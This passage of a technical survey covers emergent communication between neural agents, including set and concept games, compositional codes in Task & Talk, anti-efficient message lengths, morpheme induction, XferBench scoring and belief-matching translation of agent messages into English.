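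Among the most frequent symbols, one went with birds on branches, another with dogs indoors, and another with objects that glow in the dark. A person can see what the pictures for each symbol have in common, though English has no single word for it. The symbols also worked for categories the agents had never seen, and the pair with separate vision networks won 72% of its games on 80 of these. Dessì and colleagues did not test the code with human listeners, and they left open whether it is clear enough for people to use.

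### Games about sets

Altering a picture removes some of the low-level cues that agents can exploit. Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, changed what the message had to be about. In a game about one red triangle, they argued, nothing encourages agents to develop a word for red or for triangles. They compared three games:

- In the *reference game*, the message is about a single object.
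- In the *set game*, the speaker must convey a group of targets that share a concept, such as ten different red triangles among ten distractors. The listener sees the same pictures.
- In the *concept game*, the listener sees other examples of the concept than the speaker does.

These games used computer-drawn shapes and photographs of birds. For the birds, the concept was the species. The match between messages and concepts was measured with adjusted mutual information, which is corrected so that chance scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1. The listener judged each picture separately, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

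| Game | Accuracy on new shape concepts | Match between messages and concepts, shapes | The same, birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 98% | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Set | 87% | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Concept | 75% | 0.66 | 0.26 |

The agents with the best scores had the least systematic language. In the reference game the speaker sent many different messages for red triangles, while in the concept game it usually sent the same five-symbol string. Larger sets also led to more structured messages.

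Training on sets carried over to single objects, but training on single objects did not carry over to sets. In the shapes world, agents trained on the set game scored 91% on the reference game. Agents trained on the reference game scored 56% on the set game and 50%, which is chance, on the concept game. This is good evidence that the reference-game agents' messages had described particular pictures.

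The gain was much smaller for birds than for shapes, and a match with concepts does not mean that a person could work out the parts of a message. Mu and Goodman found that one speaker's message for "yellow and triangle" combined symbols from its messages for "yellow" and "triangle", but its message for "green and triangle" used symbols from "green" and none from "triangle". Someone who had learned the first pattern would misread the second message. The method also brings back human labels, since someone has to decide which birds belong to the same species before the agents can play.

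### Full marks without shared meanings

All these remedies concern how symbols relate to the world. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, found that two agents can also disagree about what their symbols mean and never lose a game. Their agents sit in separate rooms and take turns as speaker and listener. The speaker sees a red or a green light and sends a signal, and the listener responds by opening or closing a switch. Each light has only one right action, and neither agent knows the rule. Both learn whether the round succeeded, but the speaker never sees what the listener did.

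Suppose red calls for opening the switch. The following arrangement wins every round:

| | When speaking | When listening |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | "x" for red, "y" for green | opens on "y", closes on "x" |
| **Agent B** | "y" for red, "x" for green | opens on "x", closes on "y" |

When A sends "x" for red, B correctly opens the switch. If A received "x", it would close the switch. The two agents have settled on a separate code for each direction of communication, and the reward can't reveal the mismatch.

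Kondylidis and colleagues ran this experiment 1,000 times. The pairs always reached full reward, but only about half of the rounds ended with the listener doing what the speaker itself would have done on hearing the signal. In about 40% of the runs the listener always did this, and in another 40% it almost never did.

The mismatch became apparent when a newcomer joined. After the same number of additional rounds, the groups of three averaged a reward of 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means they won 90% of rounds. The groups that had started with shared meanings recovered fully, so the shortfall came from the others.

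Three agents who all play with one another from the start avoid the problem. The third agent's listening code has to fit the speaking codes of both others, so those two must speak alike, and the same holds for every pair. In the experiment, such groups reached shared meanings in about 98% of rounds, and a fourth member could join without trouble. Groups of three or four had the same problem when some members never played together, so size alone does not prevent it.

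The agents in the earlier games had fixed roles, so this mismatch could not arise there. It could arise between one person and one machine, whose senses are very different, and Kondylidis and colleagues meant their separate rooms to represent such a pair. They suggest adding a third party that plays with both.

### Agents that see the world differently

Agents with different senses have fewer shared details to exploit than agents with the same kind of vision network. In *Mutual Influence between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (2021), Ohmer, Marino and colleagues built agents whose vision exaggerated colour, size or shape, and found that these biases influenced what the messages conveyed.

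In *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities*, Pitzer and Mihai (2026) gave the speaker sounds and the listener pictures. For example, the speaker might hear a bark, and the listener would have to find the dog. Messages were strings of bits. These agents developed consistent messages, but needed longer ones than agents that both heard sounds.

The bits had no meanings of their own. What each one contributed depended on the bits around it, so such a message can't be read bit by bit. In one case, flipping the last bit of the message for a heart shape reduced the listener's accuracy to chance, but that bit was also off for all the other shapes, so it couldn't stand for "heart".

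The codes were also private to the pair. When Pitzer and Mihai connected the speaker to a listener that had learned with another partner, accuracy was 9.2%, no better than chance. It rose to 53.3% after two passes of retraining through the data and to 84.2% after a hundred, so a new listener can learn an unfamiliar code quickly. Meanwhile, the speaker's accuracy with its original partner fell from 82.5% to 71.2%, because the speaker had also adjusted to the new listener.

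Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026), in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, measured how much two agents can share as their vision grows apart. Their game has no reward for picking a target. One agent proposes a message for a photograph, and the other tends to adopt it if it suits its own view of the photograph better than the message it would have chosen. The researchers paired three sets of fixed vision networks and used RSA to measure how similar the networks in each pair were. Afterwards they tested whether one agent's message let the other find the right photograph among ten:

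| Vision networks | RSA score between them | Right photograph found |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1.00 | 75.5% |
| Larger and smaller version of one network | 0.42 | 62.0% |
| Two networks trained by different methods | 0.07 | 35.5% |

With moderately different networks, the agents shared 39% fewer messages, but each message still covered a fairly narrow group of pictures. With very different networks, they shared far fewer messages, each covering a broad mixture of objects, and the messages matched one agent's view of the photographs more closely than the other's. These results come from three runs per condition and a single collection of photographs. They suggest that differences in vision alone do not push a code towards the concepts people use, and may instead make it coarser and closer to one agent's view.

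## Vocabulary size and memory: a question-and-answer game about colour, shape and style

Symbols can refer to recognisable things without combining in a regular way, as in Mu and Goodman's code for shapes. A code is compositional if the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts and their order. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) found that agents developed such a code only when the vocabulary was minimal and one agent had no memory.

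### The game

The game, Task & Talk, has 64 objects, one for every combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles (such as dotted or filled). One agent, the answerer, sees an object. The other, the questioner, doesn't see it but knows which two attributes it has to find out, such as colour and style. A round goes like this:

1. The questioner sends one symbol, and the answerer replies with one symbol.
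2. They do the same a second time.
3. The questioner names the two attribute values, in the order its task lists them.

Both agents score 1 if both values are right and −10 otherwise. They learn by REINFORCE and take turns speaking and listening. The answerer receives colour, shape and style as three separate inputs, so it doesn't have to discover these attributes in a picture. Kottur and colleagues trained the agents on about 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest, which combined familiar attributes in new ways.

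### Sixty-four symbols each: a codebook

When both agents had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions. It used its two replies to identify the whole object, and the questioner then reported whichever attributes it needed. For example, 14 followed by 31 and 40 followed by 1 both meant a red filled triangle. Two replies can form 4,096 pairs, enough for 64 pairs per object.

Nothing in this code stands for "red", so learning the entry for the red filled triangle doesn't help a person or the questioner work out the entry for the red filled square.

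### Three questions and twelve replies: meaning that depends on context

Kottur and colleagues then tried the vocabulary sizes a person might choose, with three question symbols for the three attributes and twelve reply symbols for the twelve values. The agents could still have used a codebook, since twelve symbols make 144 pairs, but they developed a different scheme.

The questioner put its whole task into the first symbol. It sent X for style and shape, Y for colour and shape, and Z for colour and style, whatever the order of the two attributes. Its second symbol followed no consistent pattern. The answerer then had to convey one of only 16 combinations, and it used its two replies jointly. For example, "5, 9" after Y could mean a red square and "5, 2" a blue circle, so 5 alone would mean neither a colour nor a shape. After Z, the same replies would stand for a colour and a style instead.

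### Three questions, four replies and no memory

In the last setting, the answerer had four symbols, and Kottur and colleagues reset its internal state after each round. It could no longer tell the first question from the second. The agents now settled on a code that a person can write down. X asked for the colour, Y for the shape and Z for the style:

| Question | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
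|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | blue | purple | green | red |
| Y | triangle | square | circle | star |

If the object is a red filled square and the task is shape and colour, the exchange is Y, 2, X, 4. Anyone who knows the table can predict the exchange for an object the agents have never discussed.

Each question symbol has one meaning, but the meaning of a reply depends on the question. "1" means blue after X and triangle after Y, much as "two" can answer "how many?" or "what time?". Four symbols can cover twelve values only if they are reused this way. The same reply to the same question means the same thing in every round.

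### Results on unseen objects

In all three settings the agents answered every question about the training objects correctly. They differed on the unseen ones:

| Question and reply symbols | Answerer's memory | Both attributes right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 and 64 | yes | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 and 12 | yes | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 and 4 | no | 74.4% | 94.9% |
| Random guessing | – | 6.3% | 43.8% |

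The test had only 78 items, six tasks for each of 13 objects, so the percentages correspond to 20, 30 and 58 correct answers. Kottur and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs, so the ten-answer gap between the first two settings could be luck. The gap to the last setting is much larger. The remaining errors in that setting came mostly from the answerer, which gave wrong replies to the right questions. The code was compositional, but the answerer's network hadn't fully learned to apply it to new combinations.

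### Why reward does not favour the readable code

The unseen objects play no part in training, so, as in the game with three objects, every winning code earns the same reward. Readable codes are rare among them. With 64 symbols for each agent, there are about 10<sup>231</sup> ways to give every object its own pair of replies, but only about 10<sup>27</sup> codes built like the table above, with one symbol for each question and one for each value. Training doesn't pick codes at random, but a codebook also has the advantage that the answerer doesn't have to learn what the questions mean.

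The last setting is different because no other kind of code can win every round. The answerer gives one of four replies twice, so there are 16 possible exchanges, exactly as many as there are combinations of values for any two attributes. A perfect code therefore can't use any exchanges to convey an attribute that the task doesn't ask for. Repeating a question is useless, because an answerer without memory gives the same reply again. That leaves three pairs of questions (X and Y, X and Z, Y and Z) for three pairs of attributes.

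Suppose asking X and Y reveals colour and shape, and asking X and Z reveals colour and style. The first pair rules out a reply to X that depends on style, and the second rules out one that depends on shape, so the reply to X can depend only on colour. In the same way, the reply to Y can depend only on shape, and the reply to Z only on style. The result also holds if the questioner chooses its second question after hearing the first reply.

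This leaves 3! × (4!)<sup>3</sup> = 82,944 perfect codes, all compositional, which differ only in what each symbol means. If the answerer keeps its memory, the first question can again stand for a whole task, and for each pair of attributes there are 16! (about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ways to match exchanges to combinations of values.

The restrictions therefore led the agents to a more human-like language by ruling out everything else, not by making them prefer it. Choosing those restrictions required knowing in advance that the world had three attributes with four values each. The parts of the code keep their meanings, as in human language, but the code is still private to the agents, and a person has to learn it before using it. Kottur and colleagues did not test it on people.

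### A harder test of the same game

Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission*, reran Task & Talk 16 times per setting and found that results varied considerably between runs. They also made the test harder by withholding every object with certain pairs of attributes, such as everything green and dotted. They did this because, in the original test, agents with one word for "red triangle" and another for "red and filled" could describe an unseen red filled triangle without having a word for red.

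The smallest vocabulary without memory was still the best setting. But removing memory made no difference when a single pair of agents trained together, which is surprising given the counting argument. This may be partly because withholding whole pairs of attributes leaves some of the 16 exchanges unused in training, so irregular codes become possible again.

Cogswell and colleagues got a larger improvement by replacing agents during training. They trained five questioners and five answerers in changing pairs and periodically replaced one of each with an untrained agent. New agents learn a regular code more easily than an irregular one. In the best configuration, accuracy on the harder test rose from 13% to 46%. The method also helped agents with 64 symbols and full memory.

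### Larger worlds need spare room

A compositional code saves memory but can need longer messages. Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, illustrate this with five shapes and five colours. A codebook has 25 entries, one for each combination, and needs 5 bits per message. A compositional code has only 10 entries but needs 6 bits, 3 for the shape and 3 for the colour. Resnick and colleagues regard the small vocabulary and missing memory in Kottur's game as two ways of limiting what agents can store.

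They tested the idea in a reconstruction game with a million objects, each with six attributes of ten possible values. The speaker sent strings of 19 to 25 bits. Telling a million objects apart takes at least 20 bits, but no pair succeeded with 20, and fully compositional codes appeared only from 24 bits, the length at which each attribute can have 4 bits to itself. Limiting the channel to the 20-bit minimum would therefore rule out the readable code in this game.

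Resnick and colleagues also expected very large networks to memorise the objects and abandon compositional codes. A few runs did memorise, including one that got every training object right and every validation object wrong. But the researchers found no size above which networks usually memorised, even at 1.5 million parameters.

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, varied the number of objects from 25 to 10,000, again in a reconstruction game. The more objects there were, the better agents did on unseen combinations. With at least 625 objects, agents needed on average 5.9 times as many possible messages as objects to learn the task. Adding more messages beyond that did not hurt their performance on unseen combinations, which Chaabouni and colleagues note contradicts Kottur's claim. The 64-symbol agents may therefore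 have done poorly as much because there were so few objects as because the vocabulary was large.

Success on unseen objects was also poor evidence that a code is readable. Chaabouni and colleagues scored how closely each position in a message tracked a single attribute, with 1 as a perfect score. Among codes that let agents get more than 98% of unseen combinations right, the score ranged from 0.02 to 0.72. In one of the higher-scoring codes, the third symbol alone gave the first attribute 89% of the time, and the first symbol settled the remaining cases. In a code that scored 0.05, no position was much use by itself, yet the listener understood over 99% of new combinations. The more compositional codes were easier for new listeners to learn, but this did not benefit agents that never had to teach anyone.

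Two of the three measures of structure that Chaabouni and colleagues used did fall as the channel grew. There is therefore some evidence that Kottur's remedy makes codes more regular, but less evidence that it helps agents handle new objects.

### A small vocabulary is not always a small channel

Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018), in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, borrowed the idea directly and gave their agents 100 symbols for 463 concepts. Even two-symbol messages allow 10,000 combinations, but when messages were limited to that length, the speaker used only 31 different ones for 363 training concepts.

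They measured structure by topographic similarity, the correlation between how different two objects are and how different their messages are. It was only 0.13 for messages of two symbols and rose to 0.26 when messages could have ten, although longer messages also allow more distinct messages. In this experiment the agents received lists of attributes as input. Agents given raw pixels struggled to produce structured messages, so Kottur's agents probably benefited from receiving colour, shape and style separately.

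Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, measured how closely symbols and concepts matched one to one, with 1 as a perfect score. Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored between 0.03 and 0.20, even with vocabularies of 5 to 15 symbols. But because messages could be up to 20 symbols long, even five symbols allowed about 10<sup>14</sup> messages. A speaker redesigned to choose similar messages in similar situations from the start scored between 0.40 and 0.54 on the same tasks.

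### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent results on small vocabularies are mixed. In *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), agents that foraged together had topographic similarity of 0.31 to 0.35 with 4, 8 or 16 symbols and 0.25 with 32. This drop agrees with Kottur, but it is smaller than the variation between runs with four symbols. By contrast, the most human-like languages in *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) used about 1,000 different symbols from vocabularies of around 10,000, while most researchers in the field allow fewer than 100. Both findings can be right, because a language can resemble human language overall without its symbols having clear meanings.

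Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Structure*, tested limits on both messages and memory with a language model, gpt-5.4-mini, in both roles. The agents did not train. They saw their last 20 rounds, and some also kept a private notebook. There were eight objects, built from two colours, two shapes and two sizes, and the listener chose among four of them:

| Possible messages | Accuracy with notebook | Accuracy without notebook |
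|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54% | 54% |
| 25 | 87% | 75% |
| 64 | 76% | 58% |

With exactly one message per object, runs either went fairly well or got stuck. If two objects shared a message early on, the agents rarely agreed on how to fix it. At 25 messages, agents without a notebook had more structured codes than those with one (topographic similarity 0.38 against 0.10), but their codes were also more ambiguous. The difference in structure is weakly similar to Kottur's result for memory. These figures come from three runs each.

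Most pairs settled on lookup tables for whole objects. One speaker wrote a partly compositional code in its notebook, beginning "A=red, B=small, C=blue, D=circle, E=square", but its listener kept a list of whole messages and still got 88% right.

Designers who limit the vocabulary also have to guess the right size. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained groups of ten agents on photographs of faces, with one symbol per message. When some agents only spoke and others only listened, ten symbols were too few for the task. With 100 symbols, two speakers chose the same symbol for the same face only 18% of the time, and with 500, only 6%.

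Agents that took both roles and learned to imitate each other didn't need the limit. They settled on 31 to 35 symbols whenever at least 35 were available, agreed more than 81% of the time and won over 96% of their games. The group therefore shared a code, but its symbols weren't necessarily easy to put into words. They generally stood for bundles of features that tend to occur together. One, for example, went with younger men with light facial hair.

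## Message length and word structure: why frequent things get long names

In human languages, frequent words tend to be short. English speakers say "of" constantly and "refrigerator" rarely. The linguist George Kingsley Zipf documented this pattern, called Zipf's law of abbreviation, in 1949, and researchers have found it in every human language they have studied. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues found in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019) that agents that choose the length of their own messages do the opposite, using longer messages for more frequent things.

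The researchers used a reconstruction game with 1,000 objects. Each object was only an index, with no colour or shape to describe, so the speaker needed a different name for each one. As with words in human speech, some objects came up far more often than others. The frequency of the object of rank r was proportional to 1/r, so the most frequent object appeared in 13% of rounds and the least frequent a thousand times less often. The speaker sent symbols until it sent an end marker or reached a limit, set at 30 symbols in the main experiments.

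With a vocabulary of 40 symbols, the best possible code would average 2.29 symbols per message, counting the end marker. The agents averaged 29.40, and their messages for the most frequent objects reached the limit of 30. With vocabularies of 5 and 10 symbols, messages averaged about 27 symbols, and the most frequent objects again got the longest ones. With 1,000 symbols, nearly every message reached the limit, and frequency no longer affected length. An earlier survey of human and animal communication had found no system that significantly favoured long signals for frequent meanings.

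### An example with five objects

Suppose there are five objects, again with frequencies in proportion to 1/r, and the speaker has two ordinary symbols and the end marker. Only one message has length 1 (the end marker alone), two have length 2 and four have length 3. An efficient code gives the shortest messages to the most frequent objects. The last column is an invented code that resembles those of the agents:

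| Object | Share of rounds | Efficient code | Same lengths, reversed | Code like the agents' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.8% | 1 | 3 | 30 |
| 2 | 21.9% | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| 3 | 14.6% | 2 | 2 | 29 |
| 4 | 10.9% | 3 | 2 | 28 |
| 5 | 8.8% | 3 | 1 | 27 |
| **Average length** | | **1.76** | **2.57** | **29.37** |

Each average weights the lengths by how often the objects occur. Giving the longest names to the most frequent objects adds only 0.8 symbols per message in the fourth column. The other 27 or so symbols in the last column come from making every name long. The real codes are similar. In a repeat of the experiment, the average length was 29.6 with all objects counted equally and 29.91 when weighted by frequency. Frequent objects get the longest names, but mainly because almost every object gets a name close to the length limit.

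### Why long messages win

The speaker has no bias toward long messages before training. Chaabouni and colleagues examined 90 untrained speakers and found that they produced symbols at random. Random messages follow Zipf's law if the vocabulary is small. Short strings are the most likely to come up, but there are few of them, so the objects that get their names first, usually the frequent ones, use them up. Training reverses this pattern, so frequent objects end up with longer messages.

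The preference for long messages seems to come from the listener. The researchers fed several kinds of message to 50 untrained listeners and measured how far apart the listeners' internal states were afterwards. The trained speakers' messages produced the most widely separated states, which made them the easiest to tell apart. Words from human languages were not easy for these networks to distinguish. Since the reward doesn't penalize length, training can lengthen messages for as long as that helps the listener. In experiments with artificial languages, people also prefer longer messages when the extra length takes no effort.

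The agents were all LSTMs, networks that read one symbol at a time and keep a running memory. Chaabouni and colleagues left other types of network to later work, so the listener's preference may not hold for them.

Most of the length is padding. *LazImpa* (Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux, 2020) replaced one symbol at a time with a random one and checked whether the listener's answer changed. On average, only 3.3 symbols per message mattered, about 11% of the total, and they came at the end. This test can miss information that several symbols repeat, and these agents often repeat symbols. In one run with a length limit of 11, the message for the fourth most frequent object was 4, 4, 152, 152, 152, 468, 642, 615, 422, 134. Still, a person who treated every number as a word would spend most of their effort on symbols that make no difference by themselves.

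### Charging for length

The simplest remedy is to add a cost to the training loss:

loss = communication error + α × message length

With α at 0.5, the average message length fell from 29.40 to 7.22 and the code followed Zipf's law. However, training took longer and fewer runs succeeded. With larger values of α, the agents often failed to agree on a code.

Rita and colleagues changed both agents. They penalized their "lazy" speaker for length only once the pair communicated well, because agents in the original game succeeded only after trying messages of more than 25 symbols. The penalty per symbol, α, is the pair's accuracy raised to the 45th power, divided by 10. It is about 0.0009 at 90% accuracy and about 0.064 at 99%, some 70 times as much.

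An "impatient" listener guesses the object after every symbol, and its loss is the average error over all its guesses. In a four-symbol message, all four guesses can be right if the first symbol identifies the object, but the first three are likely to be wrong if only the last symbol does. This rewards the speaker and listener for putting information at the start.

| Code | Average length, weighted by frequency |
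|---|---|
| Best possible | 2.29 |
| English words, in letters | 3.68 |
| Lazy speaker and impatient listener | 3.78 |
| Fixed length cost | 7.22 |
| Random typing | 21.30 |
| No length cost | 29.40 |

All the agents' codes in the table had 40 symbols and a maximum message length of 30. The design that combined laziness and impatience came close to English, and about 60% of its symbols were informative. Impatience alone gave frequent objects the shorter messages, but messages remained long overall. Laziness alone hardly shortened messages, because with an ordinary listener the information was at the end of the message. Shortening messages therefore lowered accuracy, which switched the length cost off again.

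These remedies remove padding, which makes a code easier to study, but they don't affect what the symbols mean. A person would still have to learn 1,000 arbitrary names.

### Finding the words inside a message

When objects do have attributes, a message can contain several words, but nothing marks where one ends and the next begins. Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, wrote a program to look for these words. It takes a list of messages and their meanings, finds the string of symbols and the piece of meaning that are most closely associated, records the pair, deletes it from the list and repeats the search. In one of Mu and Goodman's shape games, the program matched "32" with "circle", "7, 7" with "not blue" and "6, 12, 6, 12" with "green or yellow".

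Many of these units were longer than one symbol, averaging 1.5 to 3.1 symbols depending on the game, so treating each symbol as a word would often be a mistake. There were also many synonyms. The table gives the spread in bits, where 1 bit corresponds to two equally common options and 3 bits to eight:

| Shape game | Units found | Spread of forms for one meaning | Spread of meanings for one form |
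|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1,124 | 2.99 | 1.64 |
| Set | 396 | 1.43 | 0.74 |
| Concept | 351 | 1.04 | 0.95 |

Boldt and Mortensen explain the imbalance much as Chaabouni and colleagues explain long messages. Agents lose games when words are ambiguous, but they aren't penalized for having eight words for one thing.

The program found sensible units in English, such as the prefix "re-" and the past-tense ending "-ed", but its results on emergent languages can't be checked the same way because the correct units aren't known. It also needs to be given the meaning of each message, already divided into parts such as "green" and "circle".

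### Do agents need words to describe new things?

People can describe a thing they have never seen by combining familiar words. Lazaridou and Baroni note that researchers have seen compositional structure as a precondition for generalising at scale. If that were right, agents trained to handle new combinations would have to develop readable structure.

In their 2020 study of objects with several attributes, Chaabouni and colleagues tested this assumption with three measures of structure. One was topographic similarity. Another was the position score already described, which comes from this formula for each position in a message:

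score = (I<sub>1</sub> − I<sub>2</sub>) / H

Here I<sub>1</sub> is how much the symbol in that position reveals about the attribute it is most informative about, I<sub>2</sub> is how much it reveals about the second most, and H is the total information in the symbol. The code's score is the average over positions. The remaining measure applies the same formula to how often each symbol occurs and ignores order, since order may not affect meaning, as in "cats and dogs" and "dogs and cats".

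An invented code for three colours and three shapes illustrates how a code can score 0 on the position measure and still follow a rule. Number the colours and the shapes 0, 1 and 2. The first symbol is colour plus shape, and the second is colour plus twice the shape, with 3 subtracted as often as necessary to bring the result below 3:

| | Circle (0) | Square (1) | Star (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red (0)** | 0 0 | 1 2 | 2 1 |
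| **Green (1)** | 1 1 | 2 0 | 0 2 |
| **Blue (2)** | 2 2 | 0 1 | 1 0 |

A first symbol of 0 fits a red circle, a green star or a blue square, so on its own it gives no information about colour or shape. The same is true of every other symbol. Two different objects have the same symbol in the same place exactly when they differ in both colour and shape. A person looking for words for colours or shapes would find none, but a listener that has learned the arithmetic can decode the message for any of the nine objects, including ones it has not seen before.

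Real agents' codes are messier than this, but they also generalise without clear structure. Chaabouni and colleagues found a significant correlation between at least one measure of structure and accuracy on unseen combinations in only 4 of 141 settings, about the number expected by chance with three measures and a 1% threshold. The test was not very sensitive, though, because with the usual ten runs per setting, a correlation has to reach about 0.8 to be significant. The better evidence is that position scores varied widely among codes that handled unseen combinations almost perfectly.

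Structure did help in the other direction. Of the codes with a position score above 0.5, 90% got more than 80% of unseen combinations right. That share was 50% for the measure that ignores order and 11% for topographic similarity, the measure researchers in the field use most.

Codes that agents invent are hard to compare because they differ in many ways at once. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, built the codes by hand instead, which gave them direct control over the language, as *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (2022) points out. They found that, depending on the task, codes without compositional structure could match or beat compositional ones in both generalisation and learning speed.

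In the 2020 study, by contrast, the correlation between a code's structure and how fast new listeners learned it was 0.87 when the listeners were the original type of network and 0.35 when they were a different type. Designers who want readable structure therefore can't count on it emerging just because agents need to describe new objects. A need to teach new listeners may help, but how much depends on the listeners and the task.

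### How human-like are these languages?

Researchers can also compare a whole collection of messages with human text. Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *XferBench*, do this by measuring how useful the messages are as practice for a language model:

1. Train a small language model on 15 million symbols of the emergent language.
2. Reset the parts of the model that store information about individual symbols, so that only more general habits remain.
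3. Train the model briefly on each of ten human languages, from Basque to Urdu.
4. Measure how badly it predicts new text in those languages and average the results. A lower score is better.

Human languages gave the best scores and random symbols the worst, worse even than skipping the first step. Emergent languages were in between, about level with artificial strings of nested brackets that refer to nothing.

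*ELCC* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) then collected 73 sets of messages from earlier systems. Most scored slightly better than no practice and well below human languages. The lowest-scoring set came from a navigation game in which the speaker mostly repeated two symbols, although the agents succeeded more than 90% of the time. Messages from Mu and Goodman's concept game match concepts better than those from their ordinary reference game, but scored no better.

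The best result so far comes from *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, which describes more than 1,100 trials of different settings for an ordinary referential game. The three best languages beat every earlier emergent language. They also beat Hindi, but this means little because the tokenizer produced more than twice as many tokens for Hindi as for the same text in French, so the fixed allowance of 15 million tokens held much less Hindi. With text split by characters instead, Hindi, French and Mandarin scored about the same. The emergent languages were still far behind human languages other than Hindi.

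The agents' languages lacked the patterns Zipf described. A few hundred words make up most of any human text, followed by a long tail of rare ones, but in these languages many symbols were about equally common and the rest almost never appeared, partly because the objects were all equally likely. The speakers could stop early, but in the best settings every message ran to the maximum length.

Messages could get a perfect score and still be unreadable to people, because the score does not depend on what they refer to. If someone kept all the messages but shuffled which object each one described, the score would stay the same, while a person who had learned the old code would misread nearly everything. The test may even penalise readable codes. If all objects are equally likely, a code with exactly one symbol for each attribute value uses its symbols equally often, much like the random strings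 that scored worst. Boldt and Mortensen warn that such a fully compositional language could be very poor practice material.

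## Translating a finished code into English

Researchers can also leave the agents unchanged and translate recorded messages from their emergent language into English. They first need a rule for when an English phrase counts as the right translation of a string of numbers.

### Matching beliefs

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) proposed such a rule for agents whose messages were lists of 64 numbers instead of symbols. The agents played two referential games, one with colours and one with photographs of birds, each with two candidates. They also played a driving game in which two cars had to reach their destinations without colliding, although neither could see the other.

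An ordinary translation system picks the phrase that most often goes with a message. For an agent's message, that would be whatever people say most often in the situations where the agent sends it. Andreas and colleagues objected that this favours common phrases even if they are uninformative. If people often say "not sure", the system would translate almost every message as "not sure".

Their alternative treats a message and a phrase as equivalent if both leave a listener with the same belief about what the speaker saw. Let x be what the speaker sees, c what the listener sees, and z a message or phrase. A listener who reasons by Bayes' rule then believes:

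belief(x | z, c) = p(z | x) p(x, c) / Σ<sub>x′</sub> p(z | x′) p(x′, c)

The mismatch between a message z and a phrase w is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two beliefs, averaged over the situations in which both are likely:

mismatch(z, w) = average of Σ<sub>x</sub> belief(x | z, c) × ln [belief(x | z, c) / belief(x | w, c)]

It is 0 if the beliefs are identical, and the translation is the phrase with the smallest mismatch.

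In an invented example, an apple, a car and a dog are always in view and equally likely to be the target. The agent sends message 7 for 80% of apples, 10% of cars and 10% of dogs, so a listener who receives it assigns probability 0.8 to the apple and 0.1 to each of the others. Whatever the object, people say "not sure" 60% of the time, the right noun 36% of the time and each wrong noun 2% of the time.

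| Phrase | Belief in apple, car, dog | How often people say it when the agent sends message 7 | Mismatch with message 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not sure" | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 60% | 0.46 |
| "apple" | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 29% | 0.04 |
| "car" | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 5% | 2.07 |
| "dog" | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 5% | 2.07 |

For "apple", the sum is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05), or about 0.04. Choosing by frequency gives "not sure", and matching beliefs gives "apple".

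Andreas and colleagues also proved that a good translation limits how much reward is lost. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the mismatch is at most D, an ideal listener who hears the translation earns at most √(2D) less than one who shares the speaker's language. The bound is loose. In the example it allows a loss of 0.30, but the listener would choose the apple either way and lose nothing.

To test the method, the researchers trained a simulated person on human descriptions and had it choose between two possible situations after reading a translation. Guessing would be right half the time. The results in *Translating Neuralese* were:

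| Speaker and listener | Colours | Birds | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to agent, in their own code | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| Person to simulated person, in English | 83% | 77% | 77% |
| Agent to simulated person, most frequent phrase | 72% | 57% | 45% |
| Agent to simulated person, matched beliefs | 86% | 75% | 57% |
| Person to agent, matched beliefs | 73% | 60% | 61% |

For colours, the translated messages worked slightly better than people's own English, and Andreas and colleagues concluded that the agent had found a better strategy than the people. The driving results are much weaker. In a separate test, an agent and a recorded human driver completed 67% of their games with translated messages and 64% with phrases the translator chose at random, so the messages mattered little there.

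The simulated person agreed with real people only 83% of the time on colours and 77% on the other two games, so this test only approximates one with human listeners. The translator can only choose from a short list, such as the 50 most common two-word phrases in descriptions of the birds. The method also requires human descriptions of the same kinds of situation. For the driving game, the researchers paid people to play 382 games and send each other messages of one to three words.

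### Translating without pairs

Another approach is to train a translator on messages paired with human captions for the same pictures. *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2022) did this to score codes rather than to read them. How well a code could be translated predicted how useful it was for pretraining a language model (a correlation of 0.83 for Hebrew), while topographic similarity had almost no correlation with that usefulness (0.003).

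Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, did without pairs altogether. Their agents played with about 117,000 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection in which every photograph has five captions written by people. The speaker sent six symbols from a vocabulary of 64, and the listener had to reject nine distractors. The researchers varied how these were chosen. If the target shows a giraffe, the distractors are:

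- in the *Random* game, any photographs;
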